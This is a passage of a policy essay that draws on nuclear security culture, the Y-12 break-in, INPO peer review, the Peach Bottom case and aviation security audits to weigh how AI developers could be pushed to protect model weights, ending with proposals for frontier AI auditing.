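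### How an organisation assesses itself

The model's 30 characteristics, such as vigilance, are too general to check directly, so the IAEA breaks each one down into indicators that describe what it looks like in practice. According to Gariazzo's *Nuclear Security Culture Self Assessment Tools* (2019), the 2008 guide had 120 indicators, and a draft of the later guidance on self-assessment had 300.

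The IAEA published that guidance as No. 28-T, *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017). The procedure has six stages, which take an organisation from preparing its staff to acting on the results. The IAEA recommends gathering evidence through surveys, interviews, document reviews and observation.

Suppose a site wants to know whether its staff follow procedures. Managers explain why they are asking and promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer. A team from several departments picks the relevant indicators and turns them into statements, such as "I would report a colleague who shared a password". Employees then anonymously rate how much they agree with each one. The survey is quick and covers many people, but it doesn't show why they answered as they did. If the night shift gives low ratings, interviewers can ask why, and may learn that reporting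 a problem at night means waking a supervisor who gets angry.

The team then compares these answers with the records and with what it observes. Staff may all agree that the site repairs alarms promptly, while the maintenance log shows a backlog of months. They may say they always challenge strangers, then let an assessor without a badge walk past. These mismatches are probably the most useful findings. The team reports them to management with an action plan, which will have little effect unless it names a person and a date for each change. Organisations that want further help at this stage can use a separate IAEA guide, *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations*.

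Indonesia has unusually long experience with the method. BATAN, then the national nuclear energy agency, had promoted security culture to its whole workforce every year since 2010. *Initiating NSC Self Assessments in Indonesia Operators Level Experiences* (Khairul, 2024) reports that the agency still had trouble putting rules and procedures into practice, and that senior managers asked for a picture of the current situation. This suggests that yearly campaigns had not been enough.

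BATAN ran a trial assessment in 2012 and a second one in 2015 at its three research reactor sites, in Bandung, Yogyakarta and Serpong. The team used all four methods. About half of the employees took part in the survey, an interview or both, and the team compared security staff, managers and other employees. In *Nuclear Security Culture and Self-Assessment*, Antariksawan and Khairul (2016) presented the agency's experience to practitioners in other countries. *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture of Radioactive Source Users in BATAN* (2020) describes a later assessment of five centres that use radioactive sources in Jakarta's Pasar Jumat area, where a team of 17 surveyed 353 employees and 12 interviewers spoke to 60.

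Splitting the results by group was sensible, because an acceptable average can hide the fact that managers rate security highly and guards rate it poorly. A participation rate of half is a harder problem. If 90% of those who took part said they would report a suspicious colleague, the true figure for the workforce could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the others would, to 95%, if all of them would. The lower part of that range should be taken seriously, because people who ignore a security survey may well be the ones who ignore security rules.

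Organisations don't always want outsiders to see the results of their security culture assessments. *Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessment in a Radioactive Material Associated Facility* describes a Hungarian assessment whose conclusions could be shared, but not the answers or the scores. Withholding these protects the site but leaves other organisations with little to compare themselves against.

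### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. Liang (2012) reported in *Security Snafu* that an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists broke in before dawn on 28 July 2012. They cut through three fences, then sprayed slogans and splashed human blood on the building that holds the site's bomb-grade uranium, according to Oak Ridge Today's *IG report finds multiple system failures at Y-12, inept alarm responses* (2012).

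Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country. DOE's Office of Inspector General investigated within days, and its *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) shows that much of the equipment worked. Alarms went off at once, but one officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Another checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose. The camera showed the intruders cutting through the barriers, but the officer didn't notice them.

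The activists then beat on the wall with a hammer. Guards heard the hammering and assumed it came from maintenance workers, who they said often arrived in the dark without warning. The first officer to arrive stayed in the vehicle to take a phone call and noticed the trespassers only when they walked up and surrendered. The officer let them wander around and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor came.

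The inspectors found that other people had taught the guards to expect false alarms and broken equipment. A fixed camera covering the place where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. Managers at Y-12 had classed cameras as less than critical, so repairs could wait, although at least one other weapons site, Pantex in Texas, classed them as critical. When technicians tested one security device, they checked only that it was sending a signal. One of the device's features had failed, and nobody knew when. If that feature had been working, guards would probably have detected the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

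When security equipment at Y-12 broke, the site sent guards to check the area instead. This is a reasonable short-term precaution, but Y-12 had come to use it as a way to tolerate the faults. A senior official thought that the practice, together with the false alarms, might have made the guards complacent. Contractors and federal officials received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody assessed the faults' combined effect. Federal staff believed that a new oversight system barred them from pressing the contractor for repairs. Within 24 hours of the break-in, the site had reclassified the cameras as critical and begun repairing all its critical equipment, which suggests that the earlier delays were due more to a lack of attention than to a lack of money.

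In the IAEA's terms, almost every part of Y-12's security culture failed. People did not really expect an attack, maintenance had no firm deadlines, leaders accepted long-standing faults, and guards departed from procedure. The inspectors were more cautious, attributing the view that Y-12 had a culture problem to "some observers" and saying themselves that unjustified confidence may have led to complacency.

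Their caution is fair, because several causes were not about attitudes. One company ran the alarms and cameras while another supplied the guards under a separate contract, and the two disagreed about priorities. Funding cuts had led the guard contractor to end nightly patrols inside the site. Planners had dropped an extra barrier around the uranium building during construction, a decision some officials attributed to cost. A campaign to make guards more alert would not have fixed any of these problems, and citing "culture" can be a polite way to blame employees for managers' damaging decisions.

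New equipment alone did not solve the problem either. In 2013, Y-12 finished installing a replacement security system that cost more than $50 million. The DOE Office of Inspector General (2015) later audited the site and found that the system still performed so poorly that it needed extensive re-engineering, as quoted in *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the American watchdog group POGO.

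### When staff know the right answer

Critics of culture programmes argue that surveys measure what staff say, and the Y-12 case supports their argument. Since at least 2010, official reports had described the site's security as working well. The quarterly reports to headquarters drew on the contractors' self-assessments, and headquarters used those reports to give the contractors high ratings. The contractors' favourable opinion of their own work thus passed through two layers of government and appeared to be independently confirmed.

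Tests can mislead in the same way. On 29 August 2012, a month after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of a security knowledge test in a guard official's patrol vehicle, the day before a sample of guards was due to take it. The inspectors stopped testing and rewrote the test, according to a further inquiry by the DOE Office of Inspector General. Carelessness may partly explain the leak, since an email circulating the questions for comment had not included detailed instructions on keeping them secret. But earlier inspections at Oak Ridge had found that guards signed attendance sheets for training they never received, and that two guards looked at the scenarios for a performance test in advance.

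The four-part method in No. 28-T partly addresses this. An employee can tick the right box on a survey, but it is harder to make the survey, a private interview, six months of repair records and an assessor's own observations all agree. At Y-12, a team would have found the contradiction without any secret information if it had compared two sets of records that people already had, the contractors' positive reports and the daily list of broken equipment.

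Self-assessment remains weak where managers don't want bad news, since they choose the team and receive the report. Bringing in one or two outsiders helps, as WINS does in its paid reviews, and so does repeating the assessment to see whether a site's habits are changing. It also helps not to reward good scores, because staff will soon learn which answers their manager would like if the manager's bonus depends on the survey.

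### What AI developers could take from this

Many researchers at AI developers trained at universities, where people gain standing by publishing and helping colleagues, and their employers compete to release models quickly. Nuclear staff already follow hundreds of procedures for safety reasons, so an operator can ask them to follow one more, but an AI engineer may see the same request as bureaucracy. Requiring a second approval for every experiment could also halt research, whereas requiring two people to open a vault takes only a few minutes a day.

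It would therefore make sense to keep strict rules few, easy to follow, and limited to what matters most. A company could, for instance, require two-person approval for bulk transfers of weights but not for small tests. Leaders would have to obey the rules too, because if an executive waives a security check to meet a launch date, employees will remember that longer than any training course.

The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 shows that an insider might be after more than model weights. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026), prosecutors allege that the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, wrapped a small recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in a room where executives met. The recorder was built on a board that sells for $13.99. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National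 Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) dates the installation to about 28 September and says OpenAI staff found the device on about 30 September. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research and the company's technical progress.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and faces no espionage charge. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. In late November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their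 investigation was complete. OpenAI has found no sign that he took weights, source code or customer data.

Whatever the jury decides, somebody put a recorder in that room, and other developers can learn from how it got there and how OpenAI found it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported the details from the complaint. The room had no camera when the device was placed there. Cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it, and he had allegedly used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. Each of these actions would look innocent at a company where staff move around freely and can see one another's calendars. Encrypting the model weights would not have protected the conversation.

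OpenAI's staff found the recorder within about two days, which compares well with the six months that a camera stayed broken. If a routine search found it, other companies could copy the routine, but they would be unwise to count on an employee glancing behind the television by chance. Security staff could explain how it was found in a five-minute conversation at a workshop, and a body like WINS exists to pass on such details.

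The case also creates a risk that culture programmes will teach staff to watch colleagues because of their nationality. Officials presented the case as an attempt by a foreigner to take American technology, and AI developers employ many people from abroad. If staff learn to judge colleagues this way, they will miss insiders from their own country, and the colleagues under suspicion will be less willing to report anything. Staff need to watch for suspicious conduct, such as entering a room without permission or copying an unusual number of files.

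AI developers have one advantage over nuclear sites in that their staff work mostly on computers that keep records. A company can measure how long a departing employee's login stays active, how many temporary exceptions to access rules have outlived their purpose, and how soon staff report a fake phishing email. It could also hide a harmless recorder in a meeting room and count the days until someone hands it in. These measurements don't depend on what employees say about themselves, but they would need limits that staff accept, because people who feel spied on have less reason to cooperate.

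Such habits would help most against careless employees, insiders and intruders who rely on either. They would help less against a foreign intelligence service that enters through an unknown software flaw, because employees would have nothing to notice. The RAND study of model weights by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues accordingly recommended insider threat programmes alongside fewer copies of the weights, tighter access and outside teams hired to attack the system.

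## The case for peer review with consequences

Before intruders entered Y-12, nobody there faced consequences for leaving equipment broken. Advocates of peer review with consequences expect most good advice to be neglected in the same way. A host can thank its IPPAS reviewers and forget their recommendations, and an AI developer that invites reviewers could do the same. Advocates therefore want a bad result to have consequences for the host, such as a higher insurance premium or an uncomfortable meeting with other chief executives.

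Their main example comes from nuclear safety, not nuclear security. In 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police how they ran their plants. INPO described its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. Its reviewers look at maintenance, chemistry, training, fire protection and much else, but not at guards and fences. INPO's record can show whether pressure from peers changes how companies behave, but it is much less useful for learning how to review defences that have to stay secret.

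### How INPO grades a plant

Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members. Members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million, roughly 25 times the income of WINS. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, and utilities lend it more staff for 18 to 24 months at a time. It expected utilities to send another 650 people in 2025 for short assignments, mostly to help review one another's plants.

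INPO writes its standards with the utilities and sets them above what the law requires. Reviewers visit each plant about every two years. A full review by 18 to 25 specialists alternates with a smaller visit, whose size depends on the plant's recent performance. Reviewers watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe real work such as refuelling. After the smaller visit, INPO grades the plant from 1 to 5 and explains the results to the utility's chief executive in person.

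INPO keeps monitoring a plant after the review, whereas the IAEA does nothing more until its next visit unless the host asks. Utilities send INPO operating data every month, and each of its monitoring leaders follows about six plants. The weakest plants need a recovery plan and get help from INPO and other utilities. When an accident or near miss has lessons for everyone, INPO can issue recommendations that all members must act on, and reviewers check whether they did.

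### What a bad grade costs

The grades are not public, but INPO's president has long shown them to other chief executives at a closed session of the annual conference. Slides from the Washington think tank CSIS put chief executives' attendance at 100%. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Jim von Suskil, who oversaw nuclear operations at the utility NRG Energy, said that chief executives' peers "really challenged" them about their decisions and how they would improve.

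If a company still does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter up with the company's chief executive, then with its board. The last step is suspension from INPO. This could be expensive because, as Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, so utilities have a direct interest in one another's losses. NEIL's members let INPO send it their evaluation reports, and the results affect what they pay for insurance.

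The NRC backs up INPO and NEIL with its power to order a plant to shut down. When INPO finds something that a utility must legally report to the NRC, it tells the utility first. If the utility fails to report a breach of the rules, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. The NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects, and its staff may observe some evaluations if the utility agrees. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

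This arrangement complicates the argument for IPPAS that a host will be frank only with reviewers who can't punish it. INPO also considers confidentiality essential to frank conversation, and it forbids members to circulate its reports or use them to gain a competitive advantage. But the reports go to an insurer, and a bad report can reach the board, so a review can apparently be kept from the public and still have consequences for the host.

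### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees's history of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from the best-known reason companies would submit to such reviews. Utilities came to believe that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so a well-run company had a selfish reason to care about the worst-run one. This fear looked justified when the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan contributed to Germany's decision to close its own reactors.

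The chemical industry has had a similar experience. After the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. Research described in the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* found that an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of related businesses, and that these losses shrank once the programme began. The researchers called this a financial success. The smaller losses show that investors felt reassured, not that plants became safer, and they might have weakened the companies' reason to police one another.

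Fear for their shared reputation led nuclear utilities to inspect one another, but it also made them want damaging evidence kept quiet. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. AI companies already have good reasons for secrecy, so a shared reputation could easily encourage them to hide security problems more than to inspect one another.

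### Peach Bottom

INPO faced its hardest test at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and partly owned. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a long confidential letter about the plant to the head of a special committee of the company's board. Later that month the company forwarded the letter to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin 1988), so Pate's letter is now public and shows what INPO knew and when.

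In December 1984 INPO's reviewers found clear evidence that performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. INPO brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was so defensive at the meeting to discuss the results that INPO sent another letter. Pate flew to Philadelphia in April 1986 to see the executives privately, and in November the NRC's chairman also met the chief executive. An evaluation that autumn raised the grade to 4.

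On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) gave as the formal reason that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant in a way that protected the public. Six General Electric engineers, hired by the company to make the control room more professional, had caught the sleeping operators when INPO's reviewers had not. The engineers told management, which did not fix the problem, and then told the NRC.

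The company's own interviews included accounts of operators playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls. According to one or more witnesses, everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. The company refused an industry panel's request to let INPO see the material, then resisted a personal request from Pate, and INPO learned the details only in December 1987. The September evaluation had returned the plant to a rating of 5. When INPO's reviewers presented another set of problems that October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were bothering him when the company had just reorganised.

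Pate therefore bypassed the executives and told the board's committee that the problems came from headquarters and that the company had held operators and plant managers responsible, but apparently nobody in the corporate office. He asked the company to give copies of his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the leaders of the NRC. Austin, writing for the company, told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but also that senior management accepted full responsibility. By the time of an NRC briefing on restarting the plant, the company had a new chairman and chief executive, Joseph Paquette.

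Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damning information to the NRC. This seems to refer to Peach Bottom. If so, "leaking" is a poor description, because Pate openly asked the company to hand over the letter itself, which probably gave its executives less reason to complain.

People who favour consequences can fairly claim that INPO moved a board that had tolerated bad results for years. But INPO's strongest intervention came nine months after the regulator closed the plant, when the company needed the regulator's permission to reopen. The company had received its grade of 5 almost 15 months before the shutdown and kept running the plant. Its insurer, NEIL, should have known about the grade too, since the company had directed INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL every evaluation report. Pate's letter does not record what NEIL did, but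 whatever it charged did not stop operators from sleeping on duty. The grade, the peer pressure and the insurer had all failed to correct the problem before the regulator stepped in.

The case also supports the worry that consequences make people less honest. Philadelphia Electric's managers told outsiders that things were going well, and the operators' behaviour turned out to be more serious than the managers had told INPO. The managers might have been just as evasive with reviewers who had no influence, but a company has more reason to hide a weakness if it expects its insurer and competitors to hear about it.

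### How much credit INPO deserves

American plants have become much more reliable since 1979. The typical plant now produces more than 93% of the electricity it could, and INPO reports that far fewer plants fall into the lower grades. Camacho describes 1998 research at MIT that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the utilities' own culture, a strong independent regulator and rules that focus on the largest risks, as well as INPO. INPO's Jeff Place gave the utilities' staff most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

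Utilities also had a financial reason to follow INPO's advice. Place told Camacho that even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a utility that follows the advice may well earn more. Better security rarely brings a company such visible financial gains. An AI developer that prevents a theft sees nothing happen, while the precautions slow its researchers every day.

New reactor companies are a test of whether INPO can attract members that never lived through Three Mile Island. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another hoped to join that year, and an adviser to a third thought it too early to commit. Many of these companies came out of Silicon Valley, and most of the firms exploring new reactors have never built one. In this respect, AI developers are closer to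 the start-ups than to the utilities.

The NRC plans to reduce inspections, which Nieh has justified partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning is risky if the culture is strong because companies fear the NRC. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) summarises a February 2026 discussion, which concluded that recent developments had together challenged the agency's independence. If INPO keeps its influence while the NRC weakens, the case for peer pressure will look considerably stronger than it does now.

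### The weaker international version

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) tried to spread peer review to countries without INPO's advantages. It had no worldwide regulator or insurer behind it. Before Fukushima it aimed to review each plant about every six years, but it could do little to make a reluctant member accept a review or act on the findings.

In October 2011, seven months after the Fukushima accident, WANO's members agreed to a full review at least every four years, with a follow-up in between. They also agreed that reviewers should examine preparations for severe accidents. Earlier reviews had focused on daily operations and largely overlooked these preparations. Members accepted more frequent and broader scrutiny only after a disaster had done them serious harm.

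WANO works through four regional centres. INPO runs the one in Atlanta, whose members include companies in Canada, Romania, Mexico, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. According to the NRC report, members outside the United States voluntarily follow INPO's policy on how closely it monitors and intervenes at weak plants. This is encouraging, since American regulators don't oversee a Chinese utility. But INPO has had to share less with WANO in recent years because US export controls have become more complicated, and AI developers would probably face that obstacle from the start.

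### Would one developer's loss harm the others?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) address this question by drawing four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, based on regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in reducing the risks of frontier AI because they use the companies' expertise and resources. Five of their recommendations are for industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two are for national regulators. Including regulators seems right given what happened at Peach Bottom. However, their subject is safety more broadly, and a theft of model weights differs from an accident in ways that matter here.

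Developers have a financial reason to press each other on security when a theft from one would hurt them all. Suppose a disastrous theft from any one of five developers would cost each of them $1 billion, and one developer could cut its own risk of such a theft by five percentage points for $100 million. The precaution is worth only $50 million to that company, so it won't take it. But it is worth $250 million to the five together, so the other four have good reason to push for it. If the theft would hurt only the victim, the precaution would still cost that company more than it was worth, and the others would have no reason to care.

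How much a theft harms other developers probably depends on what the thief does. If criminals used stolen weights in an attack that killed people, the public probably wouldn't distinguish carefully between developers, and governments might restrict them all. Trout expects this kind of shared damage from an AI catastrophe. If someone published the weights, every developer would have to compete with a free copy of a rival's model. But a foreign intelligence service that steals weights will normally keep quiet and use them. The victim might never notice, or might tell nobody. Competitors could even gain if the victim's customers left. This quiet theft is the kind a state is most likely to attempt, and it gives other developers the least reason to police the victim's security.

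James Ellis, a former head of INPO, doubted that other industries could easily copy it. The subtitle of his slides, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), is a question about why it can't be replicated. Utilities had one transforming crisis, served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. AI developers compete for the same customers worldwide, and a security review would focus on their secrets. A reviewer on loan from a competitor would learn how to reach the secrets their employer would most like to have.

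Ellis also noted that INPO's founders made membership mandatory by ultimatum, and that one strong leader, Bill Lee of Duke Power, drove the effort. Shared fear alone did not bring the companies together. AI developers would also need a leader the others would follow, and a way to put pressure on any large company that stayed out.

### Who would be the insurer and the regulator?

An insurer can discipline a company only if it can tell good precautions from bad ones. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot see how their customers use and govern AI, or whether customers have the controls they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check customers' controls. Peer reviewers could help by giving an insurer a grade it could trust, as INPO does for the nuclear insurer NEIL.

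It is less clear what the policy would cover. An insurer can put a price on a reactor ruined in an accident, but nobody can confidently value the lead over competitors that a developer loses when its weights are stolen. If the thief later hurts other people, a court would have to decide how much the developer owes them. Trout says the AI insurance now on sale covers small and medium product failures, and proposes that governments require cover for catastrophes and encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom LawAI quotes, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks in a way that makes companies reduce them.

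The accident at Three Mile Island gives the sceptics some support, because the plant's owner already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers with outside shareholders. That may be true, but Peach Bottom had problems even though it was insured by a mutual.

The regulator's role is harder to fill. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, lists a permanent threat of government action among the features that made nuclear self-regulation work, along with peer pressure and fragile public trust. The United States has no agency that routinely inspects how AI developers protect their weights and can shut down a developer that protects them badly. Proposed audit bodies might inspect developers, but they would need a government to enforce their findings.

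Until then, developers could create smaller consequences themselves. Each could agree to share a single security grade, without the findings behind it, with the other companies' chief executives, and to send the full report to its own board. A large customer could ask for the grade before signing a contract. Even the grade alone would help a thief choose between five companies, so the companies would have to guard it closely. A chief executive might also dismiss a bad grade, as Philadelphia Electric's did in 1986, and there would be no regulator to halt the company's operations, as there was to shut down the utility's reactor.

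## The case for binding rules and independent audits

Philadelphia Electric got a new chief executive only after a federal regulator had closed its plant. People who want binding rules for AI developers think that order of events matters. A company can decline a peer review, ignore the advice and keep the report secret, and nobody outside will know how well it guards its models. Supporters of binding rules would therefore copy national nuclear regulators, who inspect sites without an invitation. They consider voluntary cooperation between states the weakest part of nuclear security and a poor example to follow.

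A peer review mainly helps the host, who learns what to improve, but other people bear much of the risk. If criminals used stolen model weights to attack a hospital's computers, the patients would have had no say in how the developer protected the weights. An auditor is supposed to act for such people by checking the developer's claims and telling somebody outside the company whether they are true.

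### What critics find wrong with nuclear security

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from career nuclear security specialists. In *Descending From the Summit* (2016), Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, agreed with Matthew Bunn of Harvard that the amended Convention's lack of specific standards was a serious gap. Belgium moved to put armed guards at its nuclear sites only after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and some other countries with nuclear facilities still did not require them.

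States also have not agreed on a minimum threat that every site should be able to withstand. In *Key Steps for Continuing Nuclear Security Progress*, Bunn, Malin and colleagues proposed a minimum that includes a well-placed insider, a modest group of trained and armed outsiders who can split into more than one team, and both working together. They found that security experts in several countries dismissed some tactics as implausible even though thieves had already used them elsewhere. In 2009, for example, robbers used a helicopter to raid a cash depot in Sweden. Without an agreed minimum, a visiting reviewer can ask how a state assesses threats but has little basis for telling it that it is planning for too weak a threat.

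Bunn, Roth and Tobey (2019), in *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, concluded that global nuclear security arrangements had "major weaknesses". They counted nearly 20 well-documented cases between 1992 and 2018 in which authorities seized stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In all but one, nobody has publicly confirmed which site the material came from, so outsiders cannot tell whether the security weakness there has been fixed. They also described a test at a European nuclear facility in which mock attackers completely defeated the site's security by having an insider bring in explosives and the rest arrive dressed as emergency responders.

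This is good evidence that outsiders lack assurance, but weaker evidence that compulsory audits would have stopped the thefts, many of which followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. The last publicly known seizure was in 2011, and the same authors judged the danger of nuclear terrorism somewhat lower in 2019 than in 2017.

The Nuclear Security Governance Experts Group, which also published the study of IPPAS by Nilsson and colleagues, discussed the problem at a workshop in Virginia in October 2013. According to the Stanley Foundation's *Preventing Weak Links in Nuclear Security* (2014), some experts thought that confidential, voluntary missions could not create high confidence in the long run. Countries also could not learn from one another's reviews. The workshop's report recommended that the IAEA offer missions to states, so that a reluctant government would at least have to refuse. It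 also proposed a framework convention, a broad treaty that would bring the existing rules together and could turn some voluntary practices into obligations.

Bunn, Holgate and colleagues, in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, reported in about 2020 that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had requested an IPPAS peer review mission in the previous five years. Just five (Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Sweden) had published any of the results of recent missions. They still wanted the IAEA to recommend peer review in the next edition of its guidance, and suggested that countries on good terms could review each other directly. Most of these critics would make peer review more regular and more open, and did not propose replacing it with audits.

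### A public promise to follow voluntary guidance

The most ambitious attempt to fix the problem without a new treaty came at the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, where 35 states made a joint pledge. The IAEA circulated it that October as INFCIRC/869 and any member state may join. NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* sets out the four commitments:

- Subscribe to the Fundamentals, the top tier of the Nuclear Security Series.
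- "Meet the intent" of the IAEA's recommendations and of its code of conduct for radioactive sources.
- Keep improving through self-assessment and periodic peer reviews, and act on the reviewers' recommendations.
- Ensure that the people responsible for nuclear security are demonstrably competent.

The third commitment goes well beyond the terms of an IPPAS mission, because the state promises both to invite reviewers and to act on their advice. But the pledge is political rather than legal, and it sets no interval between reviews. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Certified Training* even describes subscribers as acting "at their own discretion".

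The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014) lists the original subscribers, which included the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, Japan and Ukraine. By 2016 Jordan, India and China had brought the total to 38, and Switzerland joined in 2020. Russia, which holds more nuclear weapons and material than any other country, was not a subscriber, and it boycotted the last summit, in 2016.

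Governments chose the word "intent" because they protect their sites in different ways. Bunn, Malin and colleagues read it strictly, as a promise to make a security breach very unlikely, but a government could read it much more loosely. Bunn and colleagues also warned that states might carry out their existing commitments in ways that did little to reduce the danger.

INFCIRC/869 gave the IAEA's guidance more standing, because governments that had only received it as advice now said publicly that they would follow it, and critics could hold them to their word. It is harder to show that these governments changed their practices. The US government counted more than 20 countries that held or invited peer reviews during the summit years, though some would presumably have done so anyway. By 2020, the subscribers included most states with nuclear power plants or weapons-usable material. If only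 a third of nuclear countries had requested an IPPAS mission in five years, some subscribers had probably chosen another kind of review, were waiting longer, or had let the promise lapse.

NTI suggested that subscribers publish their regulations, an outline of reviewers' findings with the sensitive parts removed, and regular updates on what they had done in response. These steps are optional too. A similar pledge by an AI developer would be worth more if it set a date for the first review and named someone outside the company who would learn whether it took place.

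### How aviation audits security

Civil aviation shows that governments will sometimes accept compulsory security reviews. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets security standards in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international flight. A government that does not meet a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ICAO's members agreed to regular, mandatory audits of every member state, which began in 2002.

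ICAO's auditors examine how a government oversees aviation security, including what its laws require, how it trains its inspectors, and whether it makes airports correct their faults. They also visit an airport to see whether passenger screening, access control and other measures work. The government then has to send ICAO a plan for correcting the problems the auditors find. Since 2015 ICAO has varied the timing and type of its audits according to each country's record and risks.

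The full report stays confidential, but other member governments can see on a restricted website how far each country has put the main elements of oversight in place. If auditors find a serious danger and the government fails to deal with it promptly, ICAO alerts the other members. The public gets only combined figures for regions and the world, whereas ICAO publishes the results of its separate safety audits country by country.

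ICAO cannot fine a government or close an airport, so it relies on other governments, which can demand extra screening of flights from a country they distrust. Nilsson and colleagues recommended that states study ICAO's system as a model for nuclear security. The useful lesson for AI developers is that a review can be compulsory while its details remain secret, and people with a legitimate interest can still receive a summary that would be of little help to a thief.

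### Proposals for auditing AI developers

The most detailed AI proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for independent private auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against relevant standards. The auditors would interview staff and see non-public information such as training processes and governance records. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would cover four kinds of risk, one of which is theft of models and user data.

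Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence outsiders can place in an auditor's conclusions, not how secure the company is. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and assess risks across the company. For example, a level 1 auditor might read a policy that requires two people to approve any transfer of model weights, while a level 2 auditor might also check a sample of the transfer records.

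At level 4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to affect their findings, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Even a leading developer could therefore pass an audit while hiding something important. This is a considerable limitation, because the audits are meant to spare outsiders from having to trust the company.

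Some other details improve on IPPAS. An audit conclusion would expire automatically when the assumptions behind it stopped being true, for instance after a company rebuilt the system that stores its weights. Auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises, with only part of the team present. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. Another body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial auditors. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and UL Solutions, so they have some interest in the idea succeeding.

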